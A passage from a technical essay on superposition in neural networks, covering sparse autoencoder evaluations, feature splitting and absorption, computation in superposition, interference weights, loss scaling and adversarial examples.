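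Two of the baselines also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents are active, so a dictionary with a good encoder can pass them whatever its decoder's directions are. The dictionary with a random encoder avoids this problem. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, but it still reached 0.64 in probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

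They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Given these results, though, high scores on the tests are poor evidence that the model itself uses the dictionary's directions.

### An editing test that random directions fail

Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a stricter editing test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had shown which parts of the model find the answer, "Mary", and that these parts use the two names and their order.

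To change one of these attributes, the researchers took the activation vector from a second prompt that differed only in that attribute. They removed latents from the original vector and added latents from the second, changing at most two, four or six in total. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did when they swapped in the whole second vector. The limit matters because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, changing enough random directions can also edit a vector. In the Paris test, training determines which latent values to transfer, so an edit may use many of them.

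Under this limit, dictionaries with frozen random decoders did much worse than ordinary ones trained on the same kind of sentence, so trained directions capture something about this task that random directions don't. But the random dictionaries did about as well as ordinary dictionaries trained on general text, where a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents. The dictionaries behind the argument for superposition, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were also trained on general text.

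Makelov and colleagues had not tuned these autoencoders exhaustively. When they later tried newer designs on the task, some performed almost as well as features computed from labelled examples. The general dictionaries may therefore have failed more because of how they were trained than because of the model.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control randomises the model rather than the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the random copies had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model, but in the smallest models they scored lower.

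The scores fell almost to chance when the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared. Interpretable latents therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but not on the model having learned anything.

A random network can preserve sparse structure in its input. If h is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix A gives

Ah = Σᵢ fᵢ(Awᵢ),

which has the same feature values and new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a non-linearity can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect explains their results.

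A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain more interpretable directions than the model has dimensions even if the model has not learned superposition. A language model typically has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. If each token starts with its own random vector, there are more vectors than dimensions before any training. A decoder can still tell the vectors apart easily, because each position in the text holds only one token.

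In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The interpretability scores didn't capture this difference. Latents that respond to the same concept in different languages or in images are a stronger example of this independence from particular tokens, since token identity can't explain their responses. Sparse autoencoders seem to find structure that models have learned, but this leaves open whether each latent is a separate feature.

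### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model stores two features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", along perpendicular unit vectors a and b. The word "short" activates both features, so its activation vector is a + b. Other words that start with S have the activation vector a.

A dictionary that matches the model has one latent for a and another for b. It needs both to rebuild "short", and their values add up to 2. Another dictionary could have one latent for a and another for the combined direction (a + b)/√2. It would rebuild "short" perfectly using only the second latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41.

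Both dictionaries make no error, but training favours the second because fewer of its latents are active and their values add up to less. Its "starts with S" latent is active on every word that starts with S except "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the more specific "short" latent has absorbed part of the general feature. Someone who read only the inputs that activate the general latent would probably not notice that "short" was missing.

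If the dictionary is larger, this can happen to every word. If ten words start with S, each could have its own latent in the direction (a + bᵢ)/√2, leaving no latent for the letter. Any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of 1/2. Replacing the letter's latent with one for each word is a form of feature splitting. Makelov and colleagues saw feature splitting in GPT-2 Small. For attributes that have only two values, their autoencoders learned many latents without a clear interpretation.

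### What this means for counting features

Feature splitting can make a layer without superposition appear to have a lot of it. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape.

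If the six features have perpendicular directions in a six-dimensional layer, "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 1/2, because both contain "red". A researcher who mistook the latents for features would count nine overlapping features in six dimensions and conclude that the layer uses superposition, even though its six features don't overlap. Training for sparsity makes this mistake more likely, because latents for combinations let the autoencoder represent each object with one active latent instead of two.

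As properties are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of directions needed to represent them. Three properties with 100 possible values each need 300 perpendicular directions but have a million combinations. The number of latents in a dictionary therefore can't establish that the model has more features than dimensions, even if every latent is interpretable and active on the right inputs.

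Real dictionaries seem to contain such combinations. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis", where canonical units would be a single complete set of basic features. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many latents break down into others. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger dictionaries contain both finer versions of the latents in smaller ones and latents with new information, so splitting explains only part of the growth in latents.

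A dictionary can also contain too few latents. Makelov and colleagues found that when two names shared one activation vector, autoencoders learned clear latents for the name with the slightly longer feature vectors and missed most of those for the other, even though the model used both names. When they shrank the longer vectors, the autoencoders found more of the shorter ones. Dictionaries can also miss rare features, so the number of latents is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features.

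Latents also depend on the random values an autoencoder has at the start of training. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different starting values. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only around 30 per cent were shared. The model could have many more features than the dictionary can hold, so that each run learns a different selection, or many combinations of features could work equally well. If the first explanation is right, a much larger dictionary should contain most of the latents from both runs.

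### Why reconstruction does not identify the directions

In the "short" example, no reconstruction test can show which dictionary is right, because both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If b never occurs without a, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the activation vectors are equally consistent with a model that stores b separately and one that stores the combination of a and b as a single feature. Changing b on its own and observing how later layers respond might show which is right.

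Mathematicians have long known that, without strong assumptions, finding the best sparse dictionary is computationally hard and the answer may not be unique. Cui and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. The features must be extremely sparse, and the autoencoder must have sparse activations and enough latents. Nobody has established that a language model's features are sparse enough.

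Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover features from artificial data in which superposition was certain. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

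When all the features were equally common, the results depended on the type of autoencoder. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number per input, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction score can therefore learn very different dictionaries.

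The low recovery rates partly reflect how rare most features were. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. An autoencoder that learned only the common features would have found much of what matters for reconstruction. But rarity doesn't explain the failures when all features were equally common. The layer was also crowded. It had 100 dimensions, which is about what the compressed-sensing formula k log(d/k) gives for 20 active features out of 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

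TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was specific to the artificial data.

### Clusters in any space organised by meaning

Sparse autoencoders could also find interpretable latents in a space that is not made up of feature directions. Apollo Research imagines a space in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The points form clusters because many sentences are about similar things. A sentence about blue boats will be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. These clusters reflect the contents of the internet and would appear in any space organised by meaning.

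A sparse autoencoder could find clusters in a model's activations. If it may use only one latent at a time, it has to assign each input to the direction that fits it best, which is close to ordinary clustering. Its latents would be interpretable because the clusters have recognisable themes, and moving an activation vector towards a cluster would probably make the model write about that theme. We should therefore expect interpretable latents and successful steering even if the model does not have separate features for concepts such as "blue" and "boat".

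The comparison is weaker for dictionaries that use dozens or hundreds of latents at once. These dictionaries have to rebuild each vector as a sum, and clusters alone give no reason to expect sums to work well. Apollo Research accepts that fewer alternative theories would remain plausible if dictionaries reconstructed vectors better, with fewer active latents and better descriptions. It considers the alternatives plausible now because current dictionaries still make reconstruction errors and many latents are poorly described.

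One could test whether a dictionary has found features that add up or only clusters by training it on text that mentions blue things and boats but never blue boats. If the model adds up separate features, the latents for "blue" and "boat" should together reconstruct the activation vector for a blue boat. If the dictionary has found only clusters, it should do much worse on the new combination. Success would support the claim that the model adds features together, but it would not show that the model has more features than dimensions.

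### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

People who make the argument from dictionaries often also believe that a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the whole model. The DeepMind researcher's post traces this belief to two assumptions: that all or nearly all features are single directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis), and that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation.

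A direction could be important without having such a meaning. The post compares it to a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step. The variable has a clear role inside the program but may not correspond to anything in its input or output. The post also describes latents that seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural in one small circuit, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific. A label based on those texts would miss their role in the circuit.

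Some of what a model has learned may also not be stored as features. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the post distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program could have a direction for the rule that knights move in an L shape, or it could have no such direction and instead contain many small mechanisms that together make it move knights correctly.

This affects estimates of how many features remain to be found. Language models can recite facts for which researchers have found no latent, and the post suggests this is a major reason to expect far more features than current dictionaries contain. The inference holds only if a model needs a direction for each fact it can recite.

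None of this refutes superposition. The post's author, who works on sparse autoencoders, considers the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis well supported and thinks sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong version is false. A model could store thousands of features in superposition and do much of its computation in other ways.

### What would count against superposition

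Defenders of superposition can reply that we learn little about a model when a recovery method fails. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data support this reply, since most of the autoencoders failed even though the data was built with superposition. We might see unstable latents, absorption and poor editing if a model used superposition and our tools were bad at undoing it.

But this reply also weakens the original argument. If autoencoders can fail on models that use superposition, and can produce interpretable latents from random networks, their results depend only loosely on whether a model uses superposition. If we count every success as evidence for superposition and blame every failure on the autoencoder, no autoencoder result could count against superposition.

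Labelled features avoid some of these problems, because their number does not depend on the size of a dictionary. In the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each name in each role by averaging activation vectors. Replacing one direction with another reliably changed the model's answer. They describe the result as superposition in a realistic task. However, each sentence has only one name in each role, so just three of their features were active at a time. Any code can easily represent so few active features, so the result doesn't show that a layer can hold many features that combine freely.

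The most direct evidence against superposition in a layer would be a smaller dictionary that works just as well. If the millions of latents are mostly combinations, like "red circle", then sparse sums of m or fewer basic directions should be enough to rebuild the activation vectors, including those for new combinations. These directions should also allow equally precise edits.

A fair comparison has to let the small dictionary use more latents at once, because it needs both "red" and "circle" where the large one needs only "red circle". It also has to limit the number of active latents, since any m independent directions can rebuild every vector if all of them are active. Counting the bits needed to describe the activation vectors, as Fel and colleagues did for blocks, would account for both requirements. If an object has three independent properties with 100 equally likely values each, naming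 it takes about 20 bits with either dictionary, but the large dictionary has to store a million directions and the small one only 300.

If the shortest description used at most m directions, and these controlled the model as well as the larger dictionary did, the argument from dictionaries would fail for that layer. If the description used many more than m directions, combinations of a few basic features could not explain the dictionary's size. Curves could still inflate the count, as they did for the ten latents that track line length, so the comparison would have to include dictionaries made of blocks.

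## Whether networks compute with overlapping features

Storing features as a sum of directions only preserves values that a network has already computed. A language model must also compute new features, such as "is in French and mentions a dog". No weighted sum of "French" and "dog" equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the model needs a non-linearity. Each neuron provides only one, so a layer can run out of neurons as well as dimensions. Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions than the layer has neurons. A network could store features in superposition without computing this way.

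### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues looked for such computation in a second experiment with sparse features. Here the values lie between −1 and 1, and a network with one hidden layer must output the absolute value of each. One feature needs two ReLU neurons, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this arrangement. The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each neuron served one feature when features were common, but the network handled more features than it had neurons when features were sparse enough. The loss doesn't show how much this sharing helped, because making features sparser also changes the task.

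In one network, some neurons handled two features with unequal weights, which concentrated the interference where the network could remove it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2) and adds half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If only x₂ is active, with the value −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, so it correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds 1/4 to the first. If only x₁ is active, with the value 1, the activation is 2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then subtracts a large amount from the second output, and the ReLU on that output turns the negative result into zero.

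In this experiment, every feature has its own input and output, so features only have to share neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of logical ANDs, also simplifies the problem by giving each feature its own input. In a language model, features would also have to share dimensions in a layer's inputs and outputs.

### Reading an AND from many neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a layer could compute far more functions than it has neurons. Its inputs are d features that are each 0 or 1, and it must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, however, so giving each pair its own neuron is expensive. Their construction shares the neurons instead:

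- Each neuron watches a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and the neuron has a bias of −1. Its activation is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none.
- To read the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all neurons that watch both.
- If these two features are active and no others are, each of those neurons has an activation of 1, and so does the average.
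- Other active features add errors, but each of them is in only a fraction p of the subsets, so averaging dilutes its effect.

Take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05. About 25 neurons watch any given pair, and each neuron watches about 50 features, or 1,225 pairs. If four features are active, the average readings are:

| Active features in the pair | Correct AND | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
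| Both | 1 | 1.10 |
| One | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 |

Although there are fifty times as many pairs as neurons, a threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer for a typical pair. It can fail for a pair whose neurons happen to take input from many of the same other features.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer avoids such failures. For a fixed number of active features, a suitable set of connections keeps every reading within ε of the correct value on every allowed input. The required width grows only as a power of log d. This power is large, though. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula contains the factor log₂⁸ d, which is about 25 billion for a million features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the neurons have to read them through approximate readout vectors, and the width grows roughly as √d. (The paper's abstract gives a less favourable d^(2/3).)

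Computing with features also requires cleaner storage than detecting them does. A threshold may distinguish "on" from "off" for each of two features even if the gap is tiny, but Hänni and colleagues show that there may then be no single layer that makes their AND detectable in the same way. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore propose alternating between layers that compute and layers that push approximate values back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width m could then imitate a logical circuit with about m^1.5 features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, for almost all sparse inputs.

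### Why computing takes more room than storing

If only a few features are active at a time, storing d′ features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log d′. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing d′ features can take far more. They consider a network architecture that must be able to perform any task from a large family, with its parameters determining which one. For example, the tasks might be to copy d′ features to the output in any specified order, or to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs.

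The proof counts tasks. The same architecture can perform two different tasks only if its parameters differ, so it needs at least as many possible parameter settings as there are tasks. There are d′! ways to order d′ features, and specifying one takes about d′ log d′ bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, and the network has a fixed number of layers with m × m weights each, then m must be at least of order

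√(d′ log d′).

Specifying an ordering of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, a single square layer would need about 1,520 dimensions to hold that many bits. Storing a million features with two active at a time takes about 300 dimensions by Vompa's formula, at the tolerance and failure rate used earlier. The gap widens as the number of features grows, because the dimensions needed to specify an ordering grow roughly as the square root of that number, while those needed for storage grow as its logarithm.

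The bound limits what one architecture can be trained or programmed to do, so a single function from the family may need much less. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven minimum falls to about d′ bits, or √d′ dimensions. The network only has to get more than half of the test inputs right. For ANDs, Shi and colleagues specify that each test input activates one of the pairs in the task. Otherwise, a network that always output zeros could get most inputs right.

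Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound. When at most two inputs are active, these networks compute any list of d′ ANDs exactly, using a width of order √d′ log d′, and can pass the results to further layers without accumulating errors. The networks' width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

The construction by Hänni and colleagues computes about d²/2 ANDs with a width of roughly √d. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the tasks differ. Their construction computes the ANDs of all pairs, which is one fixed task, and a separate readout vector then selects each AND, whereas Adler and Shavit count the parameters that select the ANDs and put them in order for the next layer.

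The bound still permits a layer to compute many more features than it has neurons. Ignoring constants, m²/log m is about two million for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

Their networks also suggest a pattern to look for in trained networks. Hänni and colleagues assign each input a random set of neurons and compute the AND of two inputs from the neurons their sets share. When each input feeds into few outputs, Adler and Shavit instead assign each output its own random set and connect both of its inputs to that set. In 2025, Adler and others reported that this second pattern emerges in small networks trained to compute ANDs. They identified it from the signs of the weights.

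### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported another trained network that appeared to compute with overlapping features. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix mapped each input to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output.

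If each neuron computed only one function, 50 neurons could compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this, which the researchers took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

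Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The full target was ReLU(x) + x, and the residual connection was supposed to supply the x. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the connection also carried a little of each input to the other outputs. Training the neurons to correct for this is equivalent to training them without the connection on

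y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes different inputs into each target. Bhagat and colleagues then varied M:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to the baseline. The mixing had therefore not just helped training find a better way to compute the ReLUs.
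- With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03 and then rose again.
- The neurons mostly read from and wrote to a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M.

These results strongly suggest that the mixing produced the advantage, but they don't fully explain how. Weights that the researchers derived from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did. The baseline of 0.083 is exact only without mixing. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs, without error bars.

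In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x). On average, two of the 100 inputs were active. A network trained on squared error still computed half of the functions and ignored the others. They then trained networks on the average fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of size 1 counts as much as four errors of size 1/2. Under the fourth power, it counts as much as sixteen, so the loss penalizes ignoring a function much more heavily relative to small errors.

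When trained with fourth-power loss instead of squared error, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of that of the baseline that ignores half the functions. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the errors evenly. The standard deviation of the error across functions was between 3 and 5 per cent of the average, compared with almost 100 per cent under squared error. Unlike the fourth-power loss, this comparison omits interference with outputs that should be zero, because it covers only inputs on which the function in question should be positive.

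The network gave each input a code of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. An input's weights were about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and about −0.02 to the others. Each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, so two inputs shared about half a neuron on average, which means most pairs shared one neuron or none.

To check that the choice of neurons identifies the input, the researchers put the activations from one input's code neurons onto another input's code neurons. For every pair of inputs with codes of the same length, the second input's output was then the largest. They also replaced all the input weights with two values, one for neurons in an input's code and one for the rest. For the output weights, they used a rescaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which approximately undoes them. This simplified network, with only three adjustable numbers, had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. A code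 designed by hand to have small overlaps did about equally well.

The sharing reduces accuracy. When one input is active, its output is only about 81 per cent of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference. Shrinking the active outputs also shrinks the errors they cause in the many inactive ones.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, since the mixing is gone and the interventions support the proposed code. But the network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, and each input has its own coordinate. When the researchers compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, the errors became less even, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. For a network with 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the figure was 6 per cent. They did not check whether either of these networks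 used the same kind of code.

Networks trained with squared error can still share neurons, as the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues did. A likely reason for the difference is that their network had a ReLU on its outputs, which could remove negative interference, while the outputs here were linear. In a language model, further non-linear layers follow and the training objective is different, so we can't tell from either toy network how strongly language-model training favours sharing.

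### Features that are readable but unused

Even a layer with random weights makes every AND readable, as Hänni and colleagues prove. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that each neuron has a weight of +1 or −1 for each of two features, and no bias. There are four kinds of neuron, with these activations:

| Active features | Weights +1, +1 | Weights −1, −1 | Weights +1, −1 | Weights −1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
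| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND is exactly the average activation of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, minus the average for those with opposite signs. This difference is 1 in the top row and 0 in the others. Other active features add noise, but the noise shrinks as the number of neurons grows. The same neurons work for every pair of features, because each pair divides them differently into same-sign and opposite-sign neurons.

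Being able to read "is in French and mentions a dog" with a probe after a layer of a language model doesn't show that training made the layer compute this combination, let alone that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the effect could explain a 2024 finding by Marks, who could read arbitrary XORs from language models. The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is active. It equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), so a probe can read it whenever probes can read both features and their AND.

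If the probe does much better than one trained on a randomly initialised copy of the layer, training the network has probably made the feature easier to read.

### Interference weights

Overlapping features also make a model's weights harder to interpret. Multiplying the weights between two layers by feature directions and readout vectors gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. In the toy network with three features in a plane, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −1/2 to each of the other two. The network's task is to reproduce each feature, which doesn't require the −1/2 connections. They exist because the feature directions overlap.

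Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and conjecture that language models contain many of them. They consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value in a larger network without superposition. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss.

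Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. They present these results as preliminary, with low confidence.

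*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an example of interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes it worse, but other connections usually outweigh it.

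The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and passes information through 256 dimensions. The direct connections from tokens to predictions form a table of almost 17 million numbers, but only about two million parameters determine them. Training therefore can't set each connection independently, and we should expect some useless ones. These useless connections do not necessarily involve many features being active together, since each position has only one token.

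The study also covered connections to and from latents of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the model's layer of neurons. The virtual weights totalled about 331 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on predictions increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of the training loss), and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.1 nats.

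Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable, but the useful ones still outnumber the model's parameters. This could mean that each parameter contributes to several useful connections, as weights in superposition would. But the count depends on the latents, and according to the study, a better set of features would probably need fewer connections.

### What would show it in a language model

Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that language models correct errors, as their construction requires. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around activation vectors, where small changes to the vector hardly affect the output. But a model could have plateaus without computing in superposition, for example because it classifies its inputs into a few well-separated groups.

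A more direct test would check whether one layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, using functions such as combinations of many languages with many subjects. Linear probes should fail to recover these functions from the layer's input but succeed from its output, and they should do much better than on the output of the same layer with random weights. Researchers would also have to separate the neurons' output from what the residual connection carries past them, since that connection produced the misleading advantage in Braun and colleagues' network.

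Researchers could then test whether the functions share neurons. If a set of neurons encodes "French and dog", moving their activation pattern to the neurons that encode "German and cat" should change the layer's output to the second combination. Silencing a neuron should weaken every function that shares it, by amounts that researchers can predict from its weights.

Finally, the researchers could change the readout of "French and dog" while keeping the readouts of "French" and "dog" fixed. If later layers use the computed feature, the model's behaviour should change as though the combination had appeared or disappeared. This would need to work for more functions than the layer has neurons, including on combinations of inputs that the researchers did not use to find the codes. If it worked for only a few functions, the rest could be by-products that can be read out but that later layers don't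 use, like the ANDs in a random network.

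## Loss scaling, adversarial examples and side effects of fine-tuning

Researchers have also used superposition to explain three behaviors of whole networks. Language models improve at predicting text at a regular rate as they get larger, small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave in general. Overlapping features could produce all three effects, but showing that they do so in ordinary networks requires separate evidence.

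### Why loss could fall as layers widen

As language models grow, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, falls roughly as a power of their size. This pattern is called a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace it to overlap between features. They trained the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on features that differ in frequency, and used weight decay to control how many of them it stored. The autoencoder stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions under ordinary weight decay, and all of them under a negative version that pulls every feature direction towards length 1.

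When the network stores only about m features, its loss comes from the features it drops. Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. The probabilities of the dropped features then add up to roughly m^(−(β−1)), and the loss falls at the same rate as m grows. The exponent depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

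When the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference. Suppose one feature is active with value v, and all directions have length 1. Each inactive feature then has a readout of v times its overlap with the active one. If features far outnumber dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least about 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 1/√m. We can write each overlap as z/√m and the bias as −c/√m, where z and c are numbers of moderate size. After the ReLU, the error is ReLU(vz − c)/√m on an inactive feature and c/√m on the active one. Adding up the squares gives

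loss ≈ [c² + (d − 1) × average of ReLU(vz − c)²] / m.

If the number of features stays fixed, nothing inside the brackets depends on m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Without the bias, the interference would add up to about v²d/(2m). When d exceeds 2m, that is worse than outputting zero for every feature. Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights and biases, but they expected biases of this size.

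Their experiments agree with the argument. They fitted the loss as a power of 1/m, using 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. The exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The rule fails when frequencies are very unequal. If β is above about 1.5, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss, and the exponent rises to about 2(β − 1).

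### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues examined the output layer of language models, treating each token as a feature. This layer has one vector per token and scores each token by the inner product of its vector with the final activation vector. Tokens far outnumber dimensions, so their vectors must overlap.

They studied four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token vectors roughly followed 1/m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

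loss = C/m^a + constant,

with the same C and a throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant covers the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the uncertainty of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

These models minimise cross-entropy, not squared error, so the toy argument needs an extra step. Liu and colleagues consider a final activation vector that points exactly along the correct token's vector, and expand the loss in powers of the overlaps. They attribute the first-order terms to the data, since "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and assume these terms don't depend on width. The second-order terms are squared overlaps, so they again scale as 1/m.

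The overlaps are weak evidence for the explanation, because random directions follow the same 1/m pattern. Stronger evidence has to come from the link between overlap and loss, which is hard to isolate because wider models are usually deeper too. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.91 in width is equivalent to about 0.36 in parameters. Any theory that predicts an exponent of 0.36 in parameters therefore fits equally well. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers before the output. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate when width and depth are balanced, but they did not measure it separately.

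Other theories also predict scaling exponents. In some, models learn separate skills in order of frequency, which gives the exponent β − 1, as in the toy network that drops features. Token frequencies have a β close to 1, so if tokens were the skills, extra width would barely reduce the loss. The fitted exponent is evidence against that version, but a skill need not be a token, and its frequency could follow a different law. Other theories treat learning as fitting a function or a curved surface, with an exponent that depends on the shape of the data. Another theory also predicts 1/m, because the independent errors of parameters that do the same job average out. It applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, which makes it less plausible for language models, but it means that an exponent near 1 is not unique to superposition.

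A direct test would vary the amount of overlap in language models of the same width and depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, may benefit from more superposition. But nGPT also differs from standard models in other ways, so its speed could have another cause.

### How small overlaps add up to an attack

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network, but not a person, give the wrong answer. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their interference partly cancels. An attacker can choose changes whose interference all pushes in the same direction.

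Suppose a network stores 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, with typical overlaps of 0.1, and an attacker changes every feature by 0.001, upwards if its overlap with a target feature is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each change adds about 0.0001 to the target's readout, and together they add about 1, enough to make an absent feature look fully active. The total length of the change is only 0.1. With random signs, the same changes would typically move the readout by about 0.01. A negative bias that removes ordinary interference therefore offers little protection against coordinated changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can repeat this at each layer, so the errors accumulate.

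Elhage and colleagues found the effect in their toy networks. They allowed changes to an input of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

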